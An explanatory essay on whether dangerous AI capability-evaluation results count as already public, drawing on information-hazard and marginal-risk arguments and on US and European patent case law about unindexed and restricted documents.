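# What counts as publicly available information when deciding whether to withhold dangerous technical results

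## The claim that a result is already public

Dual-use research produces findings that could help both people who protect others and people who mean to harm them. In artificial intelligence, much of it now comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, in which a developer, a government institute or an independent group tests whether an AI system can, for example, break into a computer network or troubleshoot laboratory work with a pathogen. Many leading AI companies publish results from these tests in model reports or system cards when they release a model.

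A *dual-use capability result* is a finding about what an AI system can do that could help both protective and harmful uses. Anyone whose test produces one has to decide what to release. Publishing it lets governments prepare and lets other researchers check the work. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) criticise model reports for often leaving out basic details of method. But where details could help a malicious user, they recommend omitting them from the public version, giving them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. This is one form of *withholding*, which means keeping back all or part of a result, whether by redaction, delay or release to selected readers only.

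People who want to publish in full often argue that the information is already public. Sometimes they are right, but a capability result has several parts, and some of them may not be public.

### The parts of a capability result

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Headline finding | A statement that the model can or cannot do the thing in question |
| Score | The numbers: accuracy, variation between runs, comparison with human experts |
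| Test method | The tasks, the grading rules and the threat model (an account of who might do what harm, and how) |
| Elicitation setup | The prompts, tools and extra training that bring out the most the model can do |
| Model outputs | What the model wrote, from one example answer to complete transcripts |
| Weights | The model's trained parameters, with which anyone who has the hardware can run it |

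Evaluators already treat these parts differently. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends generally making headline findings public and keeping fully specified threat models among trusted experts. It also recommends publishing a sample test question with hazardous specifics, such as the name of a virus, blacked out. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted elicitation details made public, but too few agreed for the Forum to recommend it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes, within elicitation, between testing for dangerous capabilities and methods for drawing out more of them, and says the methods could be sensitive to share.

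According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), full transcripts of model outputs help outside evaluators catch faulty methods and misleading results, but may also reveal hazardous information. Weights are the extreme case because developers cannot recall them after release, and users can bypass built-in safeguards through further training, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. Releasing weights also comes close to releasing the scores and outputs, since anyone with the hardware can rerun the tests.

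Researchers can publish good evidence for a finding without publishing the means of reproducing the danger. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares this to the practice of drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on adverse events but withhold the synthesis route.

### The argument and its two premises

Written out, the "already public" argument is short:

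1. The information is already public.
2. Repeating public information adds no harm.
3. Therefore, publishing the result adds no harm.

The argument that repeating a result does no harm because it is already public works only if "public" keeps the same meaning throughout. In practice the meaning tends to change. If "public" means that a determined stranger could have obtained the document, it is easy to show that a lot of information is public, but repeating it in a widely read report might well add harm, because few people had made the effort to obtain it. If "public" means that everyone likely to misuse the information already has it, repeating it is harmless, but hardly any document qualifies.

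Whether information is public depends partly on how "public" is defined. Two people can agree on every fact about a talk given to sixty people, with no recording and no slides online, and still disagree about whether its contents are public. They need a rule for what counts, and the right rule may depend on why they are asking. The claim that repeating information adds no harm is a factual one, which no definition can settle. It depends on who will read the new publication, what they would have found without it, and what they are able to do with it.

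Whether a result is already public also depends on which information the speaker means. The biology in a test question may come from a textbook, while the finding that a particular model can use that biology is new. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes the distinctive danger of AI research systems to their ability to connect literature search, design, planning and troubleshooting, beyond the technical knowledge they hold. If that is right, showing that all the underlying information was public does not show that the capability result was public too.

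Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied the standard vocabulary for the harm premise. It defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separates specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from general ideas, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs. He also describes an *attention hazard*, the risk of pointing people to information or ideas they would otherwise have overlooked, even if these are already in the open literature. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless methods for a good one, and a publication that singles out the potent ones shortens the search even if it contains nothing new. A headline finding can do this just by naming a model and a type of task.

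Bostrom calls it a mistake to assume that an idea in the public domain can do no further harm. He also says that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Both publishing and withholding an idea can therefore draw harmful attention to it. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious any of these harms are. His typology gives a reason to doubt the harm premise in general, but does not show that it fails in a given case.

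Researchers who use this argument often apply it selectively, which seems sensible. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how outsiders can influence what AI search engines cite, argues that publication is justified partly because manipulators can already buy or observe the know-how. It reports its measurements but withholds the templates for generating the content, because those would directly lower the barrier to misuse. If manipulators could buy equivalent templates just as easily, the same argument would favour releasing them too, so the researchers evidently do not think it covers everything in their study.

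### What attackers and defenders could already find out

In AI, systematic debate on this question goes back to a dispute over text generators. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and withheld the weights of its larger versions, fearing people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a replica to show that a malicious actor could do the same, and that partial publication was therefore futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, and released its code and dataset. They reasoned that attackers could easily build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

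Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observed that both sides had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where researchers routinely disclose software flaws. They proposed a framework for checking whether the borrowing was justified. Its central concept is *counterfactual possession*, meaning whether a person would have acquired the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it independently or by getting it from someone else. Publication gives little to attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway. The same is true of defenders, and in that case the usual argument for openness is weaker.

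Readers must be able to understand and apply a result, not just possess it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to have found it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on which part of the result is published. A strong scientific insight helps very capable groups that had just missed it. Code helps less capable users, because an expert could have rebuilt it from the paper. Weights help people who could not afford to train the model. So anyone who claims that "attackers already have this" needs to specify which attackers and which part of the result they mean. A state-run disinformation unit may gain nothing from a release that is very useful to a fraudster, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release by the most capable wrongdoers alone.

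The framework adds further conditions for defenders: somebody has to work on a solution, an effective one has to exist, and people have to adopt it without undue burden. Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People identify each other by voice, and a patch can't change that habit. They tentatively conclude that publishing will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument is theoretical, with no measurements behind it, and it leaves out the wider benefits of open science, which they say could outweigh a security loss.

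In one step of the framework, Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside two arguments they sometimes make: that another group will soon publish the same thing, and that their paper adds only an increment to the existing literature. Researchers would instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This makes sense for a series of small additions, because if every author points to the previous paper, the field can publish something whole that no single author would have released. It is less convincing when a paper only repeats public material. No field-wide policy can unpublish a textbook, and an author who restates two sentences of it can fairly claim that the restatement changes little, apart from any attention it draws.

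### Marginal risk

Later work turned counterfactual possession into something closer to a quantity, *marginal risk*, which is the risk a publication adds beyond what existing sources already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, brought the idea into the debate over models with openly available weights. They asked how much such models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. They thought the marginal risk was low in some areas, including automated detection of software vulnerabilities. Their main finding, across seven kinds of misuse, was that past studies in most cases had not clearly assessed marginal risk.

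Marginal risk, unlike absolute risk (the total amount), depends on the baseline the assessor subtracts. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. Williams and colleagues fear a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases are each accepted and accumulate. If, hypothetically, each release may add 5 per cent to the risk of the one before, fifteen releases roughly double the risk without any developer breaking the rule. Publications can raise risk in the same way when each becomes part of the public record used to justify the next. A fixed baseline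 would prevent this, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that organisations still have no shared baseline.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities, but notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. The most direct way to make this comparison is a human uplift study. It measures *uplift*, the improvement in people's performance at a task when they have AI help, against a baseline such as internet search. The better studies assign participants to the two conditions at random. But even a good uplift study measures what access to the model adds, while an evaluator deciding whether to publish an elicitation setup needs to know what a report about the model adds.

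### Why people turn to law

An evaluator with a publication date usually cannot wait for a test of how readers would use the report. Law seems to offer a quicker way to judge whether a result is already public, because courts and agencies have had to decide for decades whether particular documents were public, based on detailed facts. AI researchers already draw on related law. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites American statutes on atomic energy and invention secrecy to support a proposal that high-risk research groups submit their results to an authority before publication.

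The legal term is often some version of *public accessibility*, meaning whether people outside the originating group could obtain a document, and each body of law defines it differently. A legal ruling on accessibility bears on the status premise but not on the harm premise, unless the people who wrote the rule were concerned with the same harm.

Two kinds of document cause most of the difficulty. A *restricted document* is one that only some people can obtain, or that people can obtain only on conditions such as payment, a login, membership or a promise of confidentiality. An article behind a journal's subscription wall is an example. An *unindexed document* is open to anyone who reaches it, but no catalogue lists it by subject and no search will find it, like a PDF in a university web folder that anyone can open by typing the exact address. The article may have ten thousand readers and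 the PDF none, so the article is more public if the test is how many people have read it, even though the PDF is more public if the test is who is free to read it.

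## Unindexed documents in patent law

American patent officials were already deciding in 1937 whether a thesis on a university library shelf was public. This matters because a patent is a temporary exclusive right to a new invention, and an invention is not new if someone has already described it in public. Under the rule used in most of the case law, an inventor cannot patent something that a *printed publication* described more than a year before the application. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) now counts online databases, videos and social media posts as printed publications if people in the field could get at them. The guidance is in *“Printed Publications” as Prior Art* (2024), a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners.

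A dispute usually starts when an examiner or a competitor cites an old document to defeat a patent. Whoever relies on the document must prove that it was public before a cut-off date, which lawyers call the critical date.

### The reasonable-diligence test

A document is a printed publication if someone has distributed it or otherwise made it available to the extent that people "interested and ordinarily skilled in the subject matter or art" can find it with reasonable diligence. An appeals court adopted this wording in *In re Wyer* (1981), and its successor, the Federal Circuit, still uses it. "Art" in patent law means a technical field, and the skilled person is a hypothetical competent practitioner who knows roughly where the field's literature is.

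The *Wyer* court said that the rule exists to stop an inventor from withdrawing what the public already possesses. If a chemist describes a compound in a library thesis, anyone is free to make it. A later patent would take that freedom away even if nobody had used it yet, so courts don't require proof that somebody read the document. The document in *Wyer* was a patent application on microfilm at the Australian Patent Office, and the court held it public without finding that anyone had looked at it. Courts probably have a practical reason as well, since hardly anyone could prove who had opened a library book decades earlier.

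In *Voter Verified*, a commentary on the case of that name, the patent lawyer Guttag (2012) argues that courts have been applying two tests under one name. Under the dissemination test, courts consider who received the document, how many copies went out, and for how long. Under the accessibility test, they consider where the document is stored and whether anyone has catalogued it "in a meaningful way". An unindexed document that nobody circulated has to pass the accessibility test.

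### Theses on library shelves

Judge Baldwin had to decide in *In re Hall* (1986) whether a single doctoral thesis at Freiburg University in Germany could defeat an American patent application. Leo Hall, the applicant, conceded that it would if it was public. But he argued that nobody had shown when the library catalogued it, and that one copy in one library was not enough. The court relied mainly on letters from Erich Will, the head of the library's loan department. He wrote that the thesis arrived on 4 November 1977, that theses went into a special section of the users' catalogue, and that this one was "most probably" available by early December. The critical date was in late February 1978. Hall offered nothing to contradict Will, and the court accepted his account of the library's routine practice in place of an exact date.

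A chemistry professor at Reed College in Oregon wanted to patent a compound that might help treat cancer, but his students had already described it in three undergraduate theses. The chemistry library listed its theses on about 450 cards in a shoebox, filed by student name, and the main library had about 6,000 such cards. The professor himself said that anyone could examine the cards and the theses. Judge Friedman (1989), in *In re Marshall W. Cronyn*, nevertheless held that the theses were not public, because a student's name "bears no relationship to the subject of the student's thesis".

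A chemist could read 450 cards in about an hour, and these three theses had descriptive titles, though some other students' theses did not. The effort of searching therefore does not explain this result. Judge Mayer, dissenting in *In Re Marshall W. Cronyn*, thought that open shelves and even a shoebox index were enough. He cited patent office decisions from 1937 and 1952 that had treated shelving alone as publication. He has a point, because an American chemist had no obvious reason to consult a catalogue in Freiburg either, and the court in *Hall* gave none. But the majority's rule is easier to apply. It requires that someone who knows only the subject be able to find the document through the catalogue.

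*Cronyn* may also be weaker authority than it looks. When the Federal Circuit distinguished it fifteen years later, it described the theses themselves as not publicly accessible, which is hard to reconcile with what the professor had told the court.

### A poster with no copies

In the later case, Carol Klopfenstein and John Brent had found that extruding soy fibre twice increased its effect on cholesterol. In 1998 they pasted fourteen printed slides onto poster boards and showed them for two and a half days at a meeting of cereal chemists, then for less than a day at Kansas State University. They handed out no copies, and no library listed the poster. When they applied for a patent two years later, they argued that a document that had not been distributed or indexed could not be a publication.

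Judge Prost (2004), in *In Re Carol F. Klopfenstein and John L. Brent, Jr*, disagreed. Courts had often used distribution and indexing as proxies for public accessibility, she wrote, but they were only proxies. A billboard aimed at the right specialists and left up for months would be public without either. For a temporary display she weighed four factors:

- how long the display lasted
- how expert its intended audience was
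- whether the presenters could reasonably expect that nobody would copy it
- how easily a viewer could have copied it

All four factors counted against the inventors. The poster was displayed for three days, long enough for people to absorb it, and most of the audience knew the field. No notice prohibited notes or photographs. The substance was in short bullet points on eight slides, and most of it was already known, so a viewer needed to copy only a few slides to record the discovery.

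Prost meant the factor about copying to encourage inventors to keep presenting work to colleagues, so courts are slower to find a publication where professional norms protect the speaker against copying. She also noted that a talk with no slides or handouts is never a printed publication. However, a newer clause in the statute also covers inventions "otherwise available to the public", and the USPTO tells its examiners that an oral presentation at a scientific meeting may fall under that clause.

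### Documents on websites

The patent in *Voter Verified* (2012) covered voting machines that let voters check for errors before casting their ballots. An article describing much the same idea had appeared in 1986 in the *Risks Digest*, an online periodical about the dangers of computers, and had been on the web since 1995. The patent owner objected that no evidence showed an internet search engine could have found the site before the critical date in December 1999. The court agreed that there was no such evidence but still held that the article was public, since indexing was not required. People interested in electronic voting already knew the *Digest*, which had published more than a hundred articles on the subject, and its own search tool would have returned this one for words such as "vote" or "ballot".

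Guttag thought the court reached the right result for the wrong reason. The *Digest* had gone out to a mailing list of specialists for years, so the court could have relied on that dissemination and left open the harder issue of whether the article could be found on the web. Jeff Lindsay, a reader, commented that the site had instructions for search engines not to crawl it. If that was also true in 1999, the article was legally public even though no search engine would have led anyone to it.

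In *Acceleration Bay v. Activision Blizzard* (2018), putting a technical report online was not enough to make it publicly accessible. A group of video game companies relied on the report, which the computer science department of the University of California, San Diego, had put on its website in November 1999. Visitors could list reports only by author or year. The site had a search form, but the department's systems administrator testified that he did not know how it worked, had never used it to look for the report, and could not rule out that it was broken. When the patent owner's side tried keywords from the report's title and abstract, the form returned nothing. That search took place years after the relevant date, but the administrator had also said the site was running the same software as in 1999.

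The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO tribunal that hears challenges to granted patents, concluded that a skilled person would at best have skimmed hundreds of mostly irrelevant titles. Public accessibility "requires more than technical accessibility", according to the opinion reproduced in *CAFC affirms Acceleration Bay cases* (2018). The Federal Circuit upheld the Board. The law firm Shearman & Sterling noted in *Federal Circuit Affirms PTAB Finding That Article Is Not A “Printed Publication”* (2018) that nobody discussed whether Google or another outside search engine had indexed the report.

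In *M&K Holdings v. Samsung* (2021), documents counted against the patent even though the website that held them had limited search functions. They came from a joint task force that was writing an industry standard for video compression, whose members discussed them at quarterly meetings and posted them on the task force's website. The patent owner argued that the documents were hard to spot there. According to Troutman's *Federal Circuit Upholds PTAB’s Printed Publication Prior Art Analysis*, a law firm's account of the ruling, the court replied that the prominence of the channel matters, not that of each document in it. Video engineers knew the task force and could search the documents' descriptive titles. Samsung did not have to show that any engineer had opened the files.

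The most recent of these decisions required even less evidence about searching. In *Centripetal Networks, LLC v. Keysight Technologies, Inc*, Judge Lourie (2026), who also wrote *Voter Verified*, considered a user guide for a Cisco network security product. Centripetal, the patent owner, objected that there was no evidence the web page hosting the guide was searchable or meaningfully indexed. The court found it sufficient to have an archived copy of the page from before the relevant date and an expert's declaration that a skilled person would have looked for manuals from vendors in the field and found them. The opinion is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later panels.

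These outcomes make more sense if there are two ways to find a document. A searcher can look up the subject in a catalogue, as in *Hall*, or go to a place that everyone in the field knows, such as the *Risks Digest*, a standards body's website or a manufacturer's support pages. Neither way would have led a searcher to the shoebox at Reed or the report in San Diego.

The three recent cases do not support precise rules, however, because in each the Federal Circuit asked only whether a reasonable person could have accepted the Board's evidence. *Acceleration Bay* therefore does not establish that a list by author and year can never be enough. The game companies had the burden of proof and had no evidence of how many reports were on the site in 1999.

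### Web addresses at the European Patent Office

In *T 1553/06* (2012), a board of appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO) directly addressed whether a document at an unpublished web address counts as publicly available. The case was contrived as a test, but the board ruled it admissible. One document had been on the web for twenty minutes on 31 January 2000, and anyone who typed its unpublished address during that time could have read it.

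The board held that access must be possible in practice, not just in theory, and called this "direct and unambiguous access". D Young & Co's *Website and Email Prior Art* explains that the patent owner admitted that no search engine had indexed the page, and the opponent failed to prove that the address was easy to guess. The page was therefore not public. The result might have been different if people could readily have guessed the address.

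For pages that a search engine does index, the board set two conditions. Someone must be able to find the document with a public search engine, using keywords that all relate to the essence of its content, and it must stay at its address long enough for a member of the public to have direct and unambiguous access. Wolters Kluwer's *T1553/06, European Patent Office (Appeals Court), 12 March 2012* calls this a "safe test" and says that retrieval by a search engine is not enough in itself. A page that can be found only by searching for its author's name fails the test, much as the theses failed in *Cronyn*. The indexed document in the case was online for just under three weeks, which was long enough.

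The board's reasoning is a little awkward. According to *Emails* (2012), a blog post on the decision, the board accepted that the burden of getting to a document is irrelevant in principle, but worried that without a practical limit the web would fill with "hidden publications". The two ideas may be compatible if we distinguish effort from chance. A reader who makes the tiresome trip to a distant library will get the book, whereas someone guessing web addresses may never find the right one.

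The American and European approaches could classify the same document differently. The San Diego report might have counted in Europe if a search engine of 1999 had found it by subject, a point nobody raised in the American case. The *Risks Digest* article would not have met the board's two conditions if the site was closed to search engines. It passed in the United States because specialists knew where to look, which is not a factor in the European Patent Office's safe test. The office starts from access for "at least one member of the public", according to its case-law summary, *Ways of making information available to the public*, while the American test starts from a skilled person.

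### What AI search does to reasonable diligence

If reasonable diligence means using the tools of one's trade, better tools should make more documents count as public. In April 2024 the USPTO published its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence*, on how AI affects both prior art (earlier public material that counts against a patent) and what the skilled person knows. The request contained fifteen questions, according to WilmerHale's *USPTO Requests Comments Regarding AI's Impact* (2024). Those listed in DWW's *US Patent and Trademark Office Requests Comments on Impact of AI* include whether the skilled "person" must be human, how AI's availability affects that person's level of skill, and how the office should determine which AI tools are in common use.

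The USPTO's *Impact of the Proliferation of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024) then announced a public listening session. PHOSITA is patent lawyers' abbreviation for the skilled person. The office also received written replies, including the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024). A request for comments and a listening session do not change the legal test, but the question about common use is directly relevant to it, because a search that every competent engineer runs is hard to describe as more than reasonable diligence.

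An AI system that can open every report on a department's website and sort them by subject does the skimming that the Board in *Acceleration Bay* thought too much to expect. It could do the same for 450 scanned index cards. In a footnote to *In re Lister* (2009), a case about a manuscript in commercial databases, the Federal Circuit left open whether a document is public if a search returns an overwhelming number of results. A tool that reads and ranks the results would reduce that problem. So for documents posted today, the lack of a subject index probably matters less than it did in 1999.

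A page that no site links to and no crawler has visited is as hidden from an AI system as from a person. The timing of the search also matters. Guttag warned courts to judge a document by the search tools available when someone posted it, not those available at trial. That is fair to inventors, who should not lose a patent because of software nobody had when they applied. But someone deciding whether to withhold a dangerous result needs to consider future search tools. The people who might misuse the result will have later tools, which may make a document that is obscure now easier to find.

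AI also makes it less necessary to locate a document. If a developer has trained a model on an obscure report, a user may get the report's substance by asking the model a question, without learning that the report exists. The patent test is about locating a document, so it does not obviously cover this case.

### A code repository behind a direct link

Suppose an evaluator puts the code for an elicitation setup in an unlisted online repository with no password and sends the link to ten colleagues. A year later, the evaluator wants to print the code in a report and argues that it is already public because anyone with the link can open it.

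Patent law gives this argument little support. In the closest library case, *In re Bayer* (1978), a master's thesis had reached a university library but was not yet catalogued or shelved. Only someone told about it by the faculty committee could have found it, and the court called the probability of public knowledge "virtually nil". The EPO's twenty-minute page did not count as public for a similar reason. The closest computing case, *SRI International v. Internet Security Systems* (2008), is less clear. In 1997 the patent owner had temporarily posted a paper on its own file server, which anyone could enter. Most of the panel thought the facts too uncertain to settle without a trial.

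An unindexed document can count as public if something directs readers to it. In *Jazz Pharmaceuticals v. Amneal* (2018), certain materials were public because a notice in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, included instructions for getting them. No proof was needed that anyone had followed the instructions. A post on a forum that specialists read might likewise make the repository public. A copy in the Wayback Machine, which automatically archives web pages, might also do so, because the USPTO presumes that a page was publicly accessible when it was archived unless the applicant proves otherwise. This presumption is convenient for examiners, but an archived copy is weak evidence that a person could have found the page.

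Now suppose the repository has a clear title, turns up in searches and has had no visitors. Patent law would very likely treat it as public, because a skilled person could find it. A would-be misuser may never find it, because he may not know which sites specialists use or what to search for, and it may not have occurred to him that such code exists. The searcher in the patent test already has the interest and the skill. *Hall* also requires that such a reader could make the invention from the document without further research. Readers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" have the skill but would not have found the code.

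Someone who wants to cause harm may still reach a repository that patent law does not count as public, either by searching much harder than reasonable diligence requires or because he is one of the ten people with the link. These differences hardly matter in a patent case, because the court is deciding whether an inventor may take something back from everyone who was free to use it. An evaluator, however, has to estimate how many people would find the code without the report, and how many more would find it because the report included its address.

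## Restricted documents in patent law

American courts apply the same reasonable-diligence test to documents that are easy to find but restricted by a fee, a password or group membership. Judges must then decide whether the people who can get the document count as the public. This does not depend simply on how many people receive it. Courts have held that reports sent to about fifty recipients on a military project were not public, but that manuals that may have reached only ten owners of food-slicing machines were.

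### A thesis committee and a closed library

The thesis in *In re Bayer* was in the University of Toledo library, but it was uncatalogued and access to it was restricted. After its author defended it before his adviser and two other academics, the library kept it in an office that only staff could enter. Anyone else had to ask for it by author or title, or describe its subject precisely. The staff finished processing it on 7 March 1967, eight days after the critical date.

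The patent office's appeal board reasoned that the three academics who examined the thesis could have asked for it and, since nothing showed that they had a continuing duty of confidentiality, could have told other people how to get it. The board thought that access for any part of the public was enough, while the thesis's author argued that the general public must have access. Judge Baldwin (1978), in *In re Bayer*, accepted neither view. He held that a document open to only part of the public can count if the access is good enough for a court to presume that people in the field would know of the invention, and that access for three examiners was not good enough. He drew on older cases about trade catalogues, where judges had reasoned that a freely circulating catalogue informs a trade better than a single copy in a library.

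The four reports in the Federal Circuit's *Northern Telecom, Inc. v. Datapoint Corporation* (1990) had far more readers. They described AESOP-B, a military computer system that processed logistical data such as aircraft positions. The reports were unclassified, and about fifty people or organisations involved in the project had received them. But one carried a notice prohibiting reproduction and further dissemination, and the trial court found that the other three belonged to a class of documents that would have carried such a notice. Mitre, the company mainly responsible for the system, kept the reports in a library open only to people it had authorised.

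The trial court could not find that anyone exercising reasonable diligence could have obtained the reports, and the Federal Circuit agreed that they were not printed publications. It cited an earlier ruling that distribution to government agencies alone might not count as publication, while unrestricted distribution to commercial companies clearly does. However, the court held only that Datapoint, which was trying to invalidate the patent, had failed to prove its facts by the required clear and convincing evidence. The case also leaves open whether either the notice or the closed library would have been enough on its own.

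A later case, *Cordis v. Boston Scientific* (2009), more clearly supports the importance of confidentiality. Two monographs described an inventor's work on stents, small tubes that hold blood vessels open. According to Judge Reyna's summary in *Weber, Inc. v. Provisur Technologies, Inc.* (2024), the monographs went only to a handful of university and hospital colleagues and to two companies interested in selling the technology. Clear evidence showed that academic norms had created an expectation of confidentiality. Nobody had shown that companies of this kind would normally disclose such documents to outsiders or give them copies on request. A court may therefore find an expectation of confidentiality in a profession's customs, even if the document carries no confidentiality notice.

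### Dealers and customers

In July 2009 the camera maker GoPro handed out hundreds of copies of its sales catalogue at a trade show for dealers in action sports vehicles. About 150 vendors and more than 1,000 other people attended, but the show was not open to the general public. GoPro later cited the catalogue to challenge its rival Contour's patents on cameras for filming sports from the wearer's point of view. Contour objected that the organisers had not announced the show to the public and that the show was not devoted to cameras, and the Patent Trial and Appeal Board agreed.

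The Federal Circuit thought this too narrow. *They Could Have Found It* (McKinley, Kestle and Ferrill, 2018) explains that GoPro advertised its cameras for use with off-road vehicles, so a skilled person interested in such cameras would have expected to find them at the show. GoPro had also put no restrictions on the catalogue and intended it to reach the general public, according to Justia's *GoPro, Inc. v. Contour IP Holding, LLC* (2018). The court withdrew this opinion in November 2018 and issued a modified one, but JD Supra's *GoPro, Inc. v. Contour IP Holding, LLC* reports that the catalogue still counted. The dealers were a limited group, like the thesis committee in *Bayer*, but dealers have a commercial reason to pass a catalogue's contents on to customers, whereas a thesis committee's task is to decide whether a student has earned a degree.

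The document in *Centripetal v. Cisco* (2021) was a user manual for a network security system made by Sourcefire, which Cisco later bought. Customers received the manual on a disc when they bought certain products, and could also download it from a password-protected website. Centripetal, the patent owner, argued that the manual was not public because it was available only to people willing to pay $25,000 for the accompanying product.

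In *Centripetal Networks, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc.*, Judge Taranto (2021) set out findings by the Board that made the restriction look much milder. The products that came with the manual started at $1,385, and 586 customers had received it in about two years. Customers were free to copy and distribute it for non-commercial purposes, and Sourcefire had advertised that its products came with extensive documentation. The court affirmed the Board's decision that the manual was a printed publication. It did not think the price prohibitive for people with the relevant interest and skill, since 586 of them had paid it. The opinion is nonprecedential, like the one in Centripetal's later case against Keysight.

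The terms in *Weber v. Provisur* (2024) looked stricter. Weber, which makes meat and cheese slicers, cited its own operating manuals against a competitor's patents. The parties disagreed about whether ten customers or more than forty had received the manuals. A copyright notice in them prohibited readers from reproducing or transferring them "in any way", and Weber's conditions of sale reserved its ownership of drawings and other documents. The Board counted ten customers, read both clauses as requiring confidentiality, and decided that the manuals were not public.

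The Federal Circuit reversed the Board's decision. The same copyright notice allowed owners to copy the manual for internal use, and Weber had told customers who resold a slicer to pass on the manual with it. People could also get a manual by asking a Weber employee, and one employee testified that Weber had made manuals available at some trade shows and in its showrooms. Reyna treated the clauses as claims of ownership, which do not stop an owner from making a document public. He also declined to decide how many customers there had been, because no minimum number of readers applies in every case.

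In all three cases, the company arguing that the document was public had either produced it or bought the company that did, which probably helped its argument. Weber had evidence from its own invoices, delivery notes and employees, while Datapoint had to rely on reports from a project run by Mitre. A company accused of infringing a patent also has an incentive to describe its old manuals as freely available, so companies that write restrictive notices sometimes argue later that the notices meant little.

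### Membership, and access that nobody used

The document in *Samsung v. Infobridge* (2019) was a working draft of a video compression standard from the joint task force whose papers later counted as public in *M&K Holdings*. To use the draft against an Infobridge patent, Samsung argued that it had become public at the task force's meetings, on two websites and through a mailing list. According to the National Law Review's *Accessibility, not Access is Proper Legal Touchstone for § 102(B)* (2019), the Federal Circuit did not consider the meetings, because Samsung had not made that argument to the Board. It reached different conclusions about the websites and the mailing list.

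One of the two websites required a login and password. On the open site, a visitor had to know that the relevant meeting took place in Turin, then pick the draft from a list of hundreds of documents arranged by number. Samsung had no evidence that anyone could find it by subject. The court accepted the Board's finding that only members of the task force could have found it. On this reasoning, a document is not public if the only people who know how to find it are those who created it. *M&K Holdings* had a different outcome because there was evidence that engineers could search the documents' titles.

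The draft's lead author had also emailed a download link to a mailing list of people who had attended the meeting and other "interested individuals". He testified that almost anyone who asked to join with a valid email address was accepted. The Board could not tell whether the 254 recipients were a significant share of the people skilled in the field, so it did not count the email as publication. The Federal Circuit said the Board had confused access with accessibility. Samsung had to show only that a skilled person using reasonable diligence could have obtained the draft, not that any particular person had. The court sent the case back for the Board to consider whether such a person would have joined the list, why the author had sent the email, and whether recipients were expected to keep it confidential.

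Membership therefore matters mainly because of how people join. A list that admits almost everyone who asks is more like a library that issues free cards than the closed room at Mitre, even if only 254 people have joined.

### Confidentiality and price

Lawyers quoted in Sterne Kessler's *Fed. Circ. Pushes Flexible Approach On Printed Publications* (2022) describe the court's approach as flexible and specific to each case, but say that an expectation of confidentiality appears to matter. That seems right, and as a working rule, this expectation matters more than how many people have read the document. Price alone does not make a document private. *Bayer* fits this rule poorly because no duty of confidentiality was shown there. A court may decide that a document is not public if it has very few readers and there is no other practical way to find it, even though those readers are free to talk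 about it.

The rule about price has attracted the most criticism. Centripetal asked the Supreme Court to review its case, arguing in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021) that the Federal Circuit had created one patent system for the rich and another for the poor. Centripetal relied partly on an 1890 treatise, under which a publication had to be within reach of anyone who chose to use it. Baldwin had discussed the same passage in *Bayer* and still held that access for part of the public could be enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

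Ehler (2023) develops the objection in *The Printed Publication Bar and the Price of Publicly Available Information*, an article in the *North Carolina Law Review*. A patent is a bargain in which the inventor discloses an invention to the public in return for a temporary monopoly. If the invention is already public, the inventor has nothing to offer. But Ehler argues that information behind a $25,000 price was never really in the public domain, so the court cancelled a patent to protect public knowledge that most of the public did not have. Large companies can buy the manual, but an individual inventor may spend years on an application and then lose it because of a document she could not afford. Ehler also worries that if examiners refuse future applications because of expensive documents, those documents may remain the only descriptions of the inventions.

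Some of this is overstated. The $25,000 figure was the highest price the Board found, and the cheapest product cost less than a tenth of that. American patent applications also normally become public eighteen months after filing, so a free description of the invention is often available even when the patent is refused. But Ehler is right that the court's reasoning would apply in much the same way if every product had cost $25,000, as long as enough customers had bought one.

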